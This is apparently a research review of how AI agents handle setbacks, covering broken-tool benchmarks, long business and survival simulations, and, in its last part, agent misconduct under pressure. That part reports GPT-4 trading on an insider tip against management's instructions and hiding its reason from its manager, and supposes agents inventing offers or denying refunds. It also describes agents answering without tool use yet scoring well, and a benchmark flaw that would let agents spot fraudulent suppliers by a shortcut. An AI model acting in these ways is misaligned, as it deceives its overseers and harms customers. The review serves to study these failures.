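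The most common error was to leave a promising route and never return to it. Liu and colleagues counted a tool call as progress if it produced information needed for some valid route. Even without blocking, in 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the model made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and no further progress. Across the four models, only 3.0% of failed runs included renewed progress after an unhelpful call.

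In failed *PlanBench-XL* runs with blocking, the agent had already seen at least one tool that would have helped before 71.1% of its unhelpful calls. In *Hell or High Water*, by contrast, most failed agents never found the right function. One possible reason is that the models in *PlanBench-XL* are newer and search better, but the search tools also differ, so the comparison can't show whether the models explain the difference.

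The four models ended their failed runs in very different ways.

| Model | Usual end of a failed run | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Says it can't find the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without result | 90.8% | 85.1% |

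Blocking made failures more frequent but hardly changed their form. A tester who saw only the blocked runs might conclude that the setback had made Llama invent answers, but Llama invented them even more often when nothing was blocked. GPT-5.4 gave up on tasks that its prompt described as solvable, but admitting failure is safer for users who will act on the answer than giving them a wrong refund status.

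### Other tests of broken tools and changed conditions

In *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the tools work but the situation changes during the task. For example, flight prices change when an agent is about to buy the cheapest flight. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,040 tasks built from 30 simulated tools that fail at random, and varies the quality of the plan in the prompt. The table compares these two tests with the fault-injection studies by Gupta and by Iannillo and colleagues.

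| Study | Setback | Models | Result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits and faulty data in 15–20% of calls | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | About 97% success without faults; 7.5 to 10 points lower with them | Abandoning the task after a rate limit |
| Ao and colleagues | Random tool errors | Several widely used models | 62.1% success with an optimal plan in the prompt, 50.8% with step-by-step reasoning | – |
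| Hui and colleagues | Prices, availability or access change during the task | 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.39% success with changes for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Acting on outdated information |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly permanent errors, with some wrong values and delays | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Average score of 8.08 out of 10 without faults, 3.23 with them | Finishing with a much poorer answer |

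The results are not comparable across rows. Gupta's tasks were easy, and a retry could fix most of the faults. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, 91.3% of the faults in the mix were permanent and each task relied on a single server, so some of the lost score was probably unavoidable.

Gupta reports that rate limits were the most damaging fault, but the evidence is weak. In 80 runs for each type of fault, the agents failed five with rate limits, two with incomplete data and one with timeouts. They failed three with a mixture of faults, and Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt, though this is based on a difference of only two runs.

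Hui and colleagues' 35.39% is an overall success rate that includes impossible tasks, in which the agent has to recognise that no solution exists and tell the user. By itself, the figure doesn't separate the effect of the changes from the difficulty of the tasks. In the failed runs, agents repeatedly acted on outdated information, misjudged what had changed, and didn't check whether the new plan had worked.

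Iannillo and colleagues found that agents still completed between 88% and 97% of runs with faults, depending on the model and the harness. But in 56% of all runs with faults, the agents delivered an answer of substantially lower quality. An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of this damage.

Some high scores also had nothing to do with recovery. In one run, an agent did every unit conversion from memory and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, although it had no results from the tools it was supposed to use. The language model that graded the answers gave reasonable marks to 27 runs without tool results among the 450 with faults, and to 21 among the 450 control runs. In 17 of the 27, the agent never called a tool, so no fault could have occurred.

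### Why silent failures can do more damage

An error message interrupts the plan where something went wrong. If a tool instead fails silently, it returns a wrong value that looks usable. The agent passes this value to the next tool and builds further steps on the result, so the problem may appear far from its cause. The wrong value also stays in the record of the run, which the agent reads before each new step.

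Liu and colleagues found that after a silent failure, agents used the wrong value as an input to a later call in 42.2% of cases. The figure was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3. Agents never used an error message as an input. The simulator rejected calls with these wrong values, which limited the damage. A real booking system might well accept a wrong but plausible date.

In *When Tools Fail*, the nine models recovered on average from about 81% of temporary faults that produced an error message, but only 28% of silent ones. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and 18%. That gap is smaller partly because agents did badly with permanent faults even when they got an error message. The gap between silent faults and those with an error message persisted even when the prompt warned the agent about faulty tools.

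In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, by contrast, a missing tool clearly hurt the agent's results, while a wrong value hardly affected them. The difference probably depends on whether the agent went on to use the wrong value. That study judged only the final state of the environment, so a wrong value did no harm unless the agent acted on it, whereas a missing tool always forces the agent to change its plan. In *When Tools Fail*, the fault affects a tool on the planned route, and later steps usually need its output.

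A silent failure is therefore worse mainly when later steps depend on the wrong value and nothing else in the task would expose it. Testers can check this for each fault by tracing the value through the run, as Liu and colleagues did.

### Retrying too long, giving up too soon

Retrying is sensible at first, but its value falls quickly. Suppose half of all faults are permanent, and each of the others has a 50% chance of clearing at each retry. The first retry then has a 25% chance of working. Each failure makes it more likely that the fault is permanent, so the chance falls to 17% on the second retry, 10% on the third and 6% on the fourth. If nearly all faults are permanent, as in the mix used by Iannillo and colleagues, even the first retry is rarely worth making.

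Real agents sometimes retry too many times and sometimes give up too soon. Iannillo and colleagues flagged 38 runs in which an agent kept calling a failing tool, on average about four times in a row. Gupta's agents sometimes abandoned a task after hitting a rate limit, although waiting and trying again would often have been enough. A fixed number of retries can't solve both problems, so the agent has to base its response on the cause given in the error message.

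Searching can become as repetitive as retrying. In *PlanBench-XL*, Gemini 3.5 Flash used 58 turns per task on average, compared with 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made about ten searches for every tool call. Yet Flash found slightly fewer new kinds of information than Pro and solved far fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that successful runs were shorter than failed ones. Agents naturally spend more turns on tasks they can't solve, so this doesn't mean that extra turns do harm.

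Agents can also persist with a plan after giving up on a tool it depends on. In *PlanBench-XL*, some agents received a clear error message and then searched for tools to process the broken tool's output. They had registered the failure but still planned as though the result would arrive. The error message kept a wrong value from spreading, but it did not lead them to look for another route.

Part of the reason may be that agents favour tools they have just found. In failed runs with blocking, 63.6% of the unhelpful calls used a tool from a recent search. When a helpful tool was available, it came from more than two searches earlier in 43.2% of cases. Forgetting earlier tools can't be the whole explanation, because in 53.4% of cases a helpful tool appeared again in the recent search results after the agent had gone off course, and the agent often still didn't choose it.

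### Do larger or newer models recover better?

Four of the studies allow a comparison by size, and at first sight they disagree.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Small and large models from several companies | Large models succeed far more often: 35.39% for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.92% for GPT-5.4-mini |
| Wang and colleagues | Two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5 | Larger models generally succeed more often, but blocking hurts them as well |
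| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters | Both keep about the same share of their score |
| *When Tools Fail* | Six models with published weights | With ten times the parameters, success without faults rises by 17.85 points and recovery by 4.88 |

Separating competence from recovery resolves much of the disagreement. Larger models usually solve more tasks, with or without setbacks, but none of these studies clearly shows that they lose a smaller share of their successes when setbacks occur.

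The evidence that model size doesn't help is limited, because Iannillo and colleagues tested only two models from one family. They estimate the difference between the models in the share of the score kept under faults at −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so size could still have a substantial effect in either direction. The larger model completed a smaller share of runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of that gap was also present without faults. It also met more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9) and wrote longer outputs within the same limited context window, either of which could have lowered its results.

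*When Tools Fail* concludes that as models get larger, their recovery from faults improves 3.66 times more slowly than their success on ordinary tasks. That figure comes from a line fitted to six models from four developers, and differences between developers may account for much of it. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 397 billion parameters succeeded in 42.00% of tasks without faults, and the one with 35 billion succeeded in 41.50%. Because a model more than ten times as large did about equally well on these tasks, the fitted line is very unlikely to show the effect of size alone.

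It is also uncertain whether newer models recover better. The cleanest comparison is between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which have the same number of parameters. In *Hell or High Water*, Llama 3.3 solved 64.0% of tasks when nothing was blocked, up from 42.3% for Llama 3.1, and kept 61% of its successes under blocking, up from 55%. The first improvement is large, but the second could be chance. GPT-5.4, a much later model, kept about 58% of its successes in the standard condition of *PlanBench-XL*. That benchmark has longer tasks and includes silent faults, so the comparison may well hide some progress, but the result shows that newer models can still lose a large part of their successes. All the models tested now have successors, which may do better.

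### Which remedies helped

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. *When Tools Fail* added a passage warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, with instructions to check whether results were complete and reasonable, and to stop and explain if no tool could do the job. With this passage, Claude's success rate on temporary faults with a message rose from 49.00% to 75.50%, almost its level without faults. On temporary silent faults, it rose from 5.75% to 27.75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved even more on these silent faults, from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve.

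These gains are much too large to be chance. When the researchers ran the fault-free tasks twice with the ordinary prompt, no model's two results differed by more than 3.5 points. The gains also show that the low scores with the ordinary prompt were partly due to what the agent was looking for, as Claude could evidently spot many of the nonsensical values once it had a reason to check.

But the experiment gave the warning only in runs that contained a fault. In practice, an agent would have the same prompt even when everything works. It might then reject correct data, repeat calls for no reason or stop too early, and the experiment can't show how often. The obvious next test is to give the warning in fault-free runs as well.

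Extra time helped much less. In *PlanBench-XL*, whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to continue exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than 5 points, even though this was more help than a real user could give, since the user wouldn't know that the answer was wrong. The small gains suggest that agents that have gone off course need a way to reconsider earlier options more than they need extra turns.

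A ready-made plan seems to help more. Ao and colleagues calculated the plan with the highest chance of success, given how often each tool failed. Agents with this plan in their prompt succeeded in 62.1% of tasks, compared with 50.8% for those asked to reason step by step. Agents given deliberately flawed plans still succeeded in 54.3%. Calculating such a plan requires the tools' failure rates, which operators could collect for a stable system but nobody has for a new one.

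Other additions to the prompt had mixed effects. When Wang and colleagues clarified ambiguous questions, Qwen 2.5's success rate under blocking rose from 35.3% to 47.7%, but Llama 3.3's fell from 38.9% to 36.5%. In Gupta's test, asking an agent to reflect on its mistakes didn't help. Faults lowered the reflecting agent's success rate by 10 points and the simpler agent's by 7.5, though the samples are too small to show that reflection did harm.

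Hui and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on 2,212 records of agents solving tasks with mid-course changes. They first edited recurring errors out of the records by deleting, reordering or changing tool calls. After this training, the model practiced on tasks that a program could check. It scored 27.17% on the benchmark, about the same as the far larger GLM-5.1. The researchers write in the abstract that the model outperforms frontier models, but it scored well below Claude Opus 4.6. The same process produced both the training and test tasks, so the model may have learned the style of this benchmark along with some general skill at replanning.

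Changing the harness may be as effective as changing the model. Iannillo and colleagues ran the same models in three harnesses, and scores fell least in the one built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit. Its advantage over each of the other two was just under one point out of ten, and only one of these differences was statistically significant, by a narrow margin. The harness that made the most tool calls met far more faults, 8.6 per run compared with about 2 in the others. Part of LangChain's advantage over it may therefore come from making fewer calls, not from handling errors better. For lost confirmations, UndoBench suggests changing the services, since most failures disappeared once the services recognised repeated requests.

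## What happens in long simulations of businesses and survival

A setback in a simulated business can take weeks of simulated time to have its full effect, whereas a broken tool in a short task does its damage within a few steps. Meanwhile, the agent makes hundreds of other decisions that also change the result. Most long simulations report only a final balance or progress score from runs that all include setbacks. Such a score measures how well the agent did overall when setbacks occurred, but it doesn't isolate the agent's response to them.

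### A vending machine and a delivery that wasn't late

In the original *Vending-Bench*, the agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and could run the machine for about 2,000 messages. Andon Labs added few deliberate setbacks to the simulation. Demand varied with the season and the weather, and goods took days to arrive. Even so, every model had runs that went wrong, usually after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the agents rarely recovered.

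The best-known breakdown occurred in the worst run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that earned the most on average. The agent assumed that an order had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. It gave instructions to stock the goods before they were there, which led to errors. It then concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. It could probably have solved the original problem by waiting for the delivery.

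Nothing adverse had happened in this run, so it is evidence about how an agent handles its own mistaken belief. A control run could have broken down in the same way. Andon Labs also found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

*Vending-Bench 2* adds real setbacks, including suppliers that close or try to exploit the agent, late deliveries, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. Fan and colleagues count 3,000 to 6,000 actions in a run. According to Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 averaged about $5,700 over five runs on Andon Labs' leaderboard in mid-2026, more than eleven times the starting sum. But the leaderboard has no matching runs without setbacks, and the original version can't serve as the control because the sequel also changed the length and the scoring. The $5,700 could reflect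 skilful recovery, or good products and prices that would have earned even more if no supplier had closed.

### A start-up for 500 days

In *CEO-BENCH*, the agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. It uses 34 tools and a database with 19 tables. At the start of each simulated week, the harness deletes the record of earlier actions and leaves only the instructions and a memory file that the agent writes. So an agent that doesn't write down a worrying trend may have to discover it again a week later.

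The customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a hidden maximum price and a hidden minimum quality for every price below it, and cancels when no plan is good enough for its price. These preferences drift over time, and the competitor's moves make them stricter still. Those moves come at random intervals that are longer early in the run, and later moves tend to be larger.

The economy follows a cycle with random disturbances. If *E* is the index of economic activity and μ its target at the current point in the cycle, the index on the next day is

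*E*ₜ₊₁ = *E*ₜ + η(μₜ − *E*ₜ) + σεₜ

where η sets how quickly the index returns to the cycle, εₜ is a random number and σ the size of the disturbance. A downturn lowers what customers will pay. The agent sees only averages over past periods, published with a delay, so sales may be falling before the official figures show why.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows the three models that finished above $1 million in their best run, the three that never went bankrupt, and a rule-based agent that uses no language model.

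| Agent | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $43,598 |
| Rule-based agent | – | $15,756,408 |

Ranking models by their best run favours risky strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average is about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as $0. The three models that always survived lost between 63% and 96% of their money even in their best runs. An investor and a creditor would rank these agents very differently, and three runs are too few to make either ranking reliable.

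### The agent that ignored the competitor

The rule-based agent earned more than any model. It charges fixed prices and sells to a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, another $750 a day on advertising. It adjusts server capacity and support to the number of customers, and it would cut optional spending if cash fell to $100,000. Raising that limit to $300,000 changed nothing, so the rule probably never applied. The agent doesn't read the news or respond to the competitor's moves.

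The rule-based agent had two advantages that make this comparison less damning for the models than it looks. It advertises through the channel that the simulator's own table lists as best for its customer group, while the models can't see that table and have to infer its contents from sales data. Chen and colleagues also picked it as the best of 24 variants, all run on the same seed as the models. Its $15.8 million is therefore closer to what a simple strategy can earn with hindsight than to what a simple agent would earn on its first attempt.

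Still, the result shows that the final balance depends little on recovery. The rule-based agent prospers without ever having to notice a setback or replan, because it invests so steadily that the competitor's moves don't drive its customers away. A model could lose to it by responding badly to the competitor or by choosing the wrong customers in the first week.

### How the leading models' strategies diverged

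Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small customer base, mostly from one group, until the final week. It spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups, which are harder for the competitor to copy than general ones. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51% of its budget this way, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt by day 59 in all three runs, spent 11%. Fable 5 also kept revising its plans late in the run. On day 469, it wrote a program to forecast its cash for the last five weeks under several assumptions about cancellations. The forecast for the end of the first of those weeks was about $12.46 million in the worst case and $12.60 million in the central case.

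Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early and built a larger customer base. It then became passive and collected what it could from its existing customers. On day 231 it divided them into loyal and less loyal groups to estimate who would renew. On one plan, all 10,613 of the less loyal customers due for renewal had cancelled. The company lost its last customer around the middle of the simulation and then ran on its savings. GPT-5.6 Sol's business grew even faster at the start, but the model gradually wound it down and had no customers left by day 420.

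Opus 4.8 and Sol therefore ended with more money than they started with, but no business. If recovery means that sales return to their earlier level, neither company recovered. But winding down may have been sensible, because the score excludes anything customers would have paid after day 500. To reward lasting recovery, a tester would have to give the company a value at the end, for instance by counting active subscriptions.

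A falling balance is hard to interpret too. In Fable 5's best run, cash dropped to about $626,000 by day 30 because the agent was paying for development, advertising and capacity that only brought in money later. Someone who saw only the cash balance might have mistaken the drop for the effect of a setback.

Each agent has to predict every week how much cash it will have in four weeks. Chen and colleagues use the errors in these forecasts to measure foresight. In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three models that later went bankrupt in every run. The forecasts could also show whether an agent had noticed a competitor's move. An agent that had noticed would lower its forecast before its cash began to fall.

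### Taking the competitor away

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to a control. They weakened the competitor in steps and then removed it, and the company did much better without it. This is good evidence that the competitor accounts for much of the difficulty. But they tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose best run in the standard world ended with $38,166, and the other changes in the world remained. A tester would need to run the same comparison with Fable 5 to find out whether it copes better with competition or is just better at business.

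Another experiment shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model finished above $1 million. The paper takes this as a sign that the models are weak even at short-term goals. But much of the early spending pays off only after day 50, and even an idle company loses money to fixed costs. A result for the rule-based agent over the same 50 days would show whether a profit was possible.

The harness also affected performance. Fable 5 did worse in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex, than in the simple harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. In both cases the agent took far fewer turns per simulated day. An agent that checks on its company less often has fewer chances to notice a setback, but the experiment can't show whether this caused the worse results.

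### A merchant's year with ten dated events

*E-Commerce Bench* gives the agent 100,000 yuan to run up to four online stores during the calendar year 2026. Every action except skipping to the next day uses up simulated minutes of a ten-hour working day. The market follows fixed formulas, so two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money. Each of the 18 models played through the year five times. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, almost entirely because the model behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, averaged 258,000 yuan with a standard deviation of 266,000.

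Ten market events occur on fixed dates and cover 57 days of the year. Four of them show how varied they are.

| Event | Dates | Demand | Delivery times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storm | 15–18 January | Doubles for food, falls by 80% for sports goods | 2.5 times as long for all stores |
| Factory fire | 1–7 March | Unchanged | 4 times as long for appliances and toys |
| Closure of a logistics hub | 20–24 May | Unchanged | 5 times as long for all stores |
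| Heatwave | 5–11 July | Triples for appliances, falls by 70% for sports goods | Twice as long for appliances |

The same event can hurt one store and help another, so an agent's exposure to setbacks depends on which stores it chooses. No event changes the demand for pet supplies, and deliveries to a pet shop are slower on only 17 days of the year. Longer delivery times also affect only orders placed during the event, so they may not matter to an agent with a full warehouse. If a model that sells pet supplies has a calm year, it may have chosen well or been lucky, but the result doesn't show that it can cope with a heatwave.

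In November, the news feed reports a shortage of raw materials that is partly a false alarm. Deliveries slow down for some stores, but suppliers' prices stay the same because the simulator never uses the cost increase in the event's data. An agent that stocked up early to avoid higher prices would pay for storage without saving anything on the purchase price.

Suppliers are a second source of setbacks. Each one retires after 10 to 20 completed orders, and the agent doesn't know the exact number. Because only repeated orders make a supplier retire, this affects agents that have found a good source and stayed with it. They lose the supplier and what they had learned about its lowest price, so they have to find out how low a new supplier's prices will go.

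### Who earned most and who went bankrupt

The table shows seven of the 18 models. The fall from the peak is the largest drop in total assets as a share of their highest value.

| Model | Mean final assets (yuan) | Largest fall from the peak | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 28% | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 14% | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
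| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 59% | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498,000 | 13% | 5.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416,000 | 24% | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 19% | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 98% | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

The fall from the peak includes losses that the agent caused itself as well as losses from setbacks. The bankruptcies show how important the self-inflicted losses are. Both of GPT-5.5's bankrupt runs ended on day 17. A run ends after ten overdrawn days in a row, so both accounts were already overdrawn about a week before the winter storm, the first event of the year. In one of these runs, the agent had 10 yuan left on 3 January, with daily costs of 460 yuan, because it had spent its money long before its first sales could pay out. In a run by Qwen3.5-Plus, the agent filled four stores with stock in January, couldn't sell enough of it, and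 went bankrupt in May.

The bank balance fell below zero in 17 of the 90 runs, and seven of those 17 survived. This is one of the few direct measures of recovery in the study, though the agents often caused the trouble themselves. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent had enough money in its account on the sales platform and only needed to transfer it to the bank. No tool showed the agent how many days in a row it had been overdrawn.

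Keeping a reserve protected agents from bankruptcy but didn't make them rich. The three models that always had more than 15,000 yuan in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Sol and Fable 5 kept the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. The cautious models might well have finished higher if the designers had made the setbacks harsher or less predictable.

### Fraudulent suppliers

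Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent, and they use five kinds of scam. Some inflate the price during negotiation by inventing urgency or promising discounts that never arrive. Others offer an ordinary price but then deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods, or deliver defective stock that customers return at least 40% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of all models but ranked only 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Models contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to those suppliers' share of the list, but differed in how often they then placed an order. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 4.0% of these contacts and Sol after 31.7%. Sol could still earn the most because the scams are mild. An inflated price still lies within the range that honest suppliers charge, and a short delivery still contains most of the goods. If some suppliers had taken the whole payment and delivered nothing,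 Sol would have lost far more.

Agents also returned to suppliers that had cheated them. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for products that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. The agents seem not to have noticed the fraud, although the evidence of it is often weak because defective goods get mixed with sound ones in the warehouse. The fraud ranking is also uncertain, because for 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending lost to fraud had a standard deviation across runs that was larger than its mean.

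The environment contains a flaw that could make this measure unreliable in future. Each supplier's e-mail address ends in a number, and within every product category the honest suppliers have lower numbers than the fraudulent ones. An agent that noticed this pattern could avoid fraud without judging how suppliers behave. The models tested so far apparently didn't notice it, because they would have contacted fewer fraudulent suppliers if they had.

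### The designers' own model

Fan and colleagues are mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, and they included their own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview in the test. It finished fifth overall and first among the ten models they class as open-weight. It also came first in learning over the year, which they measure by whether an agent pays less when it buys the same product from the same supplier again. Only this model and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than a random reordering of the prices they had paid.

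The results show no sign that the team tuned the benchmark to favour its own model, which earned less than a third as much as Sol. The code is public, so others can repeat the runs. But the team chose the six additional measures and knew its own model better than the others, so independent replication would be especially useful for the measure on which that model leads.

All 90 runs took place in the same world, with the same ten events and the same fraudulent suppliers, so the final assets don't isolate the response to misfortune. A control would be unusually informative here because the market adds almost no noise. A tester could turn off the ten events and have the same models run the year again. Replaying an agent's recorded actions without the events would take even less compute. It would show how much money the events cost that particular plan, though not how the agent would have acted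 in a calmer year.

### Fourteen agents in one survival world

Survival games add hunger, injury and exhaustion to the things that can go wrong. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agents into a shared online world for seven hours. Each agent controlled a character that had to eat and rest, and could gather materials, make equipment, build a 37-part house and fight through dungeons. All the agents used Claude Code as their harness. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a score of 48.7, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 47.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 46.0. GPT-6 Astra came sixth with 38.9, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 18.5.

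Nearly all the agents recovered from setbacks. Every character that ran out of food eventually found something to eat. Every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground later found a valid site, and all but one of those that lacked materials or lost a fight later succeeded. However, Lin and colleagues counted only whether an agent recovered at some point. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from Xiaomi, counted as recovered even though it received 468 rejections for invalid sites and only seven acceptances. Counting attempts or measuring the time to recovery would have distinguished it from an agent that learned from the first rejection.

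Agents did worse when no error message showed that something was missing. A finished house needs a lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone, and the instructions for it are on the same page as those for the house. Sonnet 5.5 and Astra completed all 37 parts of the house, which a visible counter tracked, and then moved on without fitting the lock. Agents also coped better with explicit errors than with silent ones in the tests with broken tools. Here, however, the agents left out a step, so this is evidence more about attention and memory than about recovery.

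Most setbacks in this world result from the agent's own choices. A character starves when the agent neglects to feed it, and it can't lose a dungeon fight if it stays out of the dungeons. Google's Gemini 4 Argon built a complete house with a lock and finished fourth with fewer actions than any other agent. But it never entered a dungeon, so its good result doesn't show how it would have handled a defeat.

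Some recoveries in combat may also have needed little skill. When an enemy knocks a character down, the enemy can keep the damage it has already taken. An agent that returns with the same tactics may then win because the enemy is already weakened. Lin and colleagues partly address this by counting the defeat of a boss separately from a fresh expedition that the character survives.

The study has no condition without setbacks and only one run, in which all the agents shared a world. The agents weren't independent, since they could trade and compete for the same resources. The researchers acknowledge that reliable comparisons need repeated runs. The gap of about one point between first and second place is too small to mean anything.

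### A grid game that can be switched to calm

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, used a much smaller world, a square grid in which the agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the five-by-five area around it and has a limited supply of energy. The game combines four kinds of disturbance:

- hidden rules and hidden cells, which the agent can explore only by spending energy
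- a changing environment, in which hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps and the agent gets moved to another place every 50 steps
- noise, so that the agent sometimes misreads a cell or fails to move
- changes in the agent's own abilities every 100 steps, such as less reliable movement.

Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes with all four disturbances active.

| Model | Wins on 6 × 6 | Wins on 8 × 8 | Wins on 10 × 10 |
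|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size. But with 50 games, a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Only the failure of Qwen3, which ran without extended reasoning, is clearly not due to chance.

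The timing of the disturbances also limits what these results show. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's average win took 23 steps, so it typically won before the first shift in conditions at step 25. Even on the largest grid, no model's average win took more than 85 steps, and the fourth disturbance, a change in the agent's abilities, came only at step 100. It therefore affected mostly games that were already going badly. The runs with the most setbacks would have the worst results even if the setbacks did no harm.

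Unlike the business simulations, this study includes a condition without disturbances. In a second experiment, the researchers switched off all disturbances except one and varied its strength. In the series on sudden moves, the undisturbed condition is the setting in which the agent is never moved. This makes it possible in principle to measure how much a single type of setback hurts each model's performance.

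Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every ten steps, and moderate noise seemed to help both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper suggests that disruption can help an agent explore, which is plausible for an agent stuck in a corner. But each setting had only five games. A model with a true win rate of 60% would win all five 8% of the time and two or fewer 32% of the time, so chance alone could produce even large differences between settings.

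Across all the games, models tended to win more often when more cells were hidden, but this may have more to do with how the game works than with how the agents behave. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that hidden cells prompt the agent to explore more systematically. But a hidden cell can also turn into a key. The agent needs three keys, and the standard map contains only two, plus two special cells that each produce a key with a probability of 0.5 if the agent has enough energy. Taken literally, this means that even a perfect player would find a third key in only 75% of games without hidden cells. Hidden cells would then raise the win rate by adding keys. To separate the two explanations, a tester could hide cells without letting them contain keys, or place a third key on every map.

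## What agents do to rules and other people under pressure

When a vending machine's supplier closes, the agent running the machine can recover its losses by inventing competitors' offers to get a discount, or by ignoring customers who paid for drinks they never received. That agent may well end the year with more money than one that found a new wholesaler and paid the usual price. A test that measures only recovery would then give the dishonest agent a higher score.

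### Misconduct with and without the setback

An agent that lies after a setback might have lied anyway. The tester needs to know how much the setback adds:

effect of the setback = rate of misconduct with the setback − rate of misconduct in the control runs.

For example, agent A misbehaves in 30 of 100 runs with a supplier failure and in 28 of 100 control runs, while agent B misbehaves in 12 of 100 runs with the failure and in 1 of 100 control runs. The setback adds 2 percentage points for A and 11 for B. A is the worse agent to employ with or without the setback, but the setback affects B's conduct far more, so a test without setbacks would make B look almost harmless.

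A setback can also raise the rate just by creating more occasions for misconduct. Suppose an agent refuses each justified refund request with probability 0.1, whatever the circumstances. A control run brings 2 requests, and a run with a long shortage brings 20. The agent refuses at least one refund in

1 − 0.9² = 19% of control runs, and 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of runs with the shortage.

The difference is 69 points, although the agent treats each customer the same way in both. The rate per run is the right figure for estimating how much harm a shortage will cause. To find out whether pressure changes the agent's behavior, the tester must compare the rates per request.

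### An insider tip after bad results

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) ran an early experiment on misconduct under pressure, in which GPT-4 acted as a trader in a simulated firm. The company's results were bad, and the agent's own attempts to find good trades had failed. It then received an insider tip about a lucrative trade. GPT-4 had been told management disapproved of insider trading, but it used the tip and hid its real reason when it reported to its manager. The researchers varied the amount of pressure, the instructions and the risk of getting caught.

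The model is now several generations old, but the design is still useful because the agent's report to its manager lets a tester distinguish breaking a rule from lying about it. A manager can correct an agent that breaks the rule and admits it. The agent faced bad results and failed trades together, so a tester would have to remove them one at a time to learn which affected its behavior, which a single calm version could not show.

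### Coffee roasters with a target out of reach

Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoffeeBench* that most tests of this kind put a single agent in a scripted world. Some misconduct, however, needs a willing partner. Their simulation has six firms (two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers), each run by a language-model agent. In the ordinary version, every agent tries to earn as much as it can over 90 days. Eight models each ran one of the roasters three times, and none ever traded with or wrote to the rival roaster.

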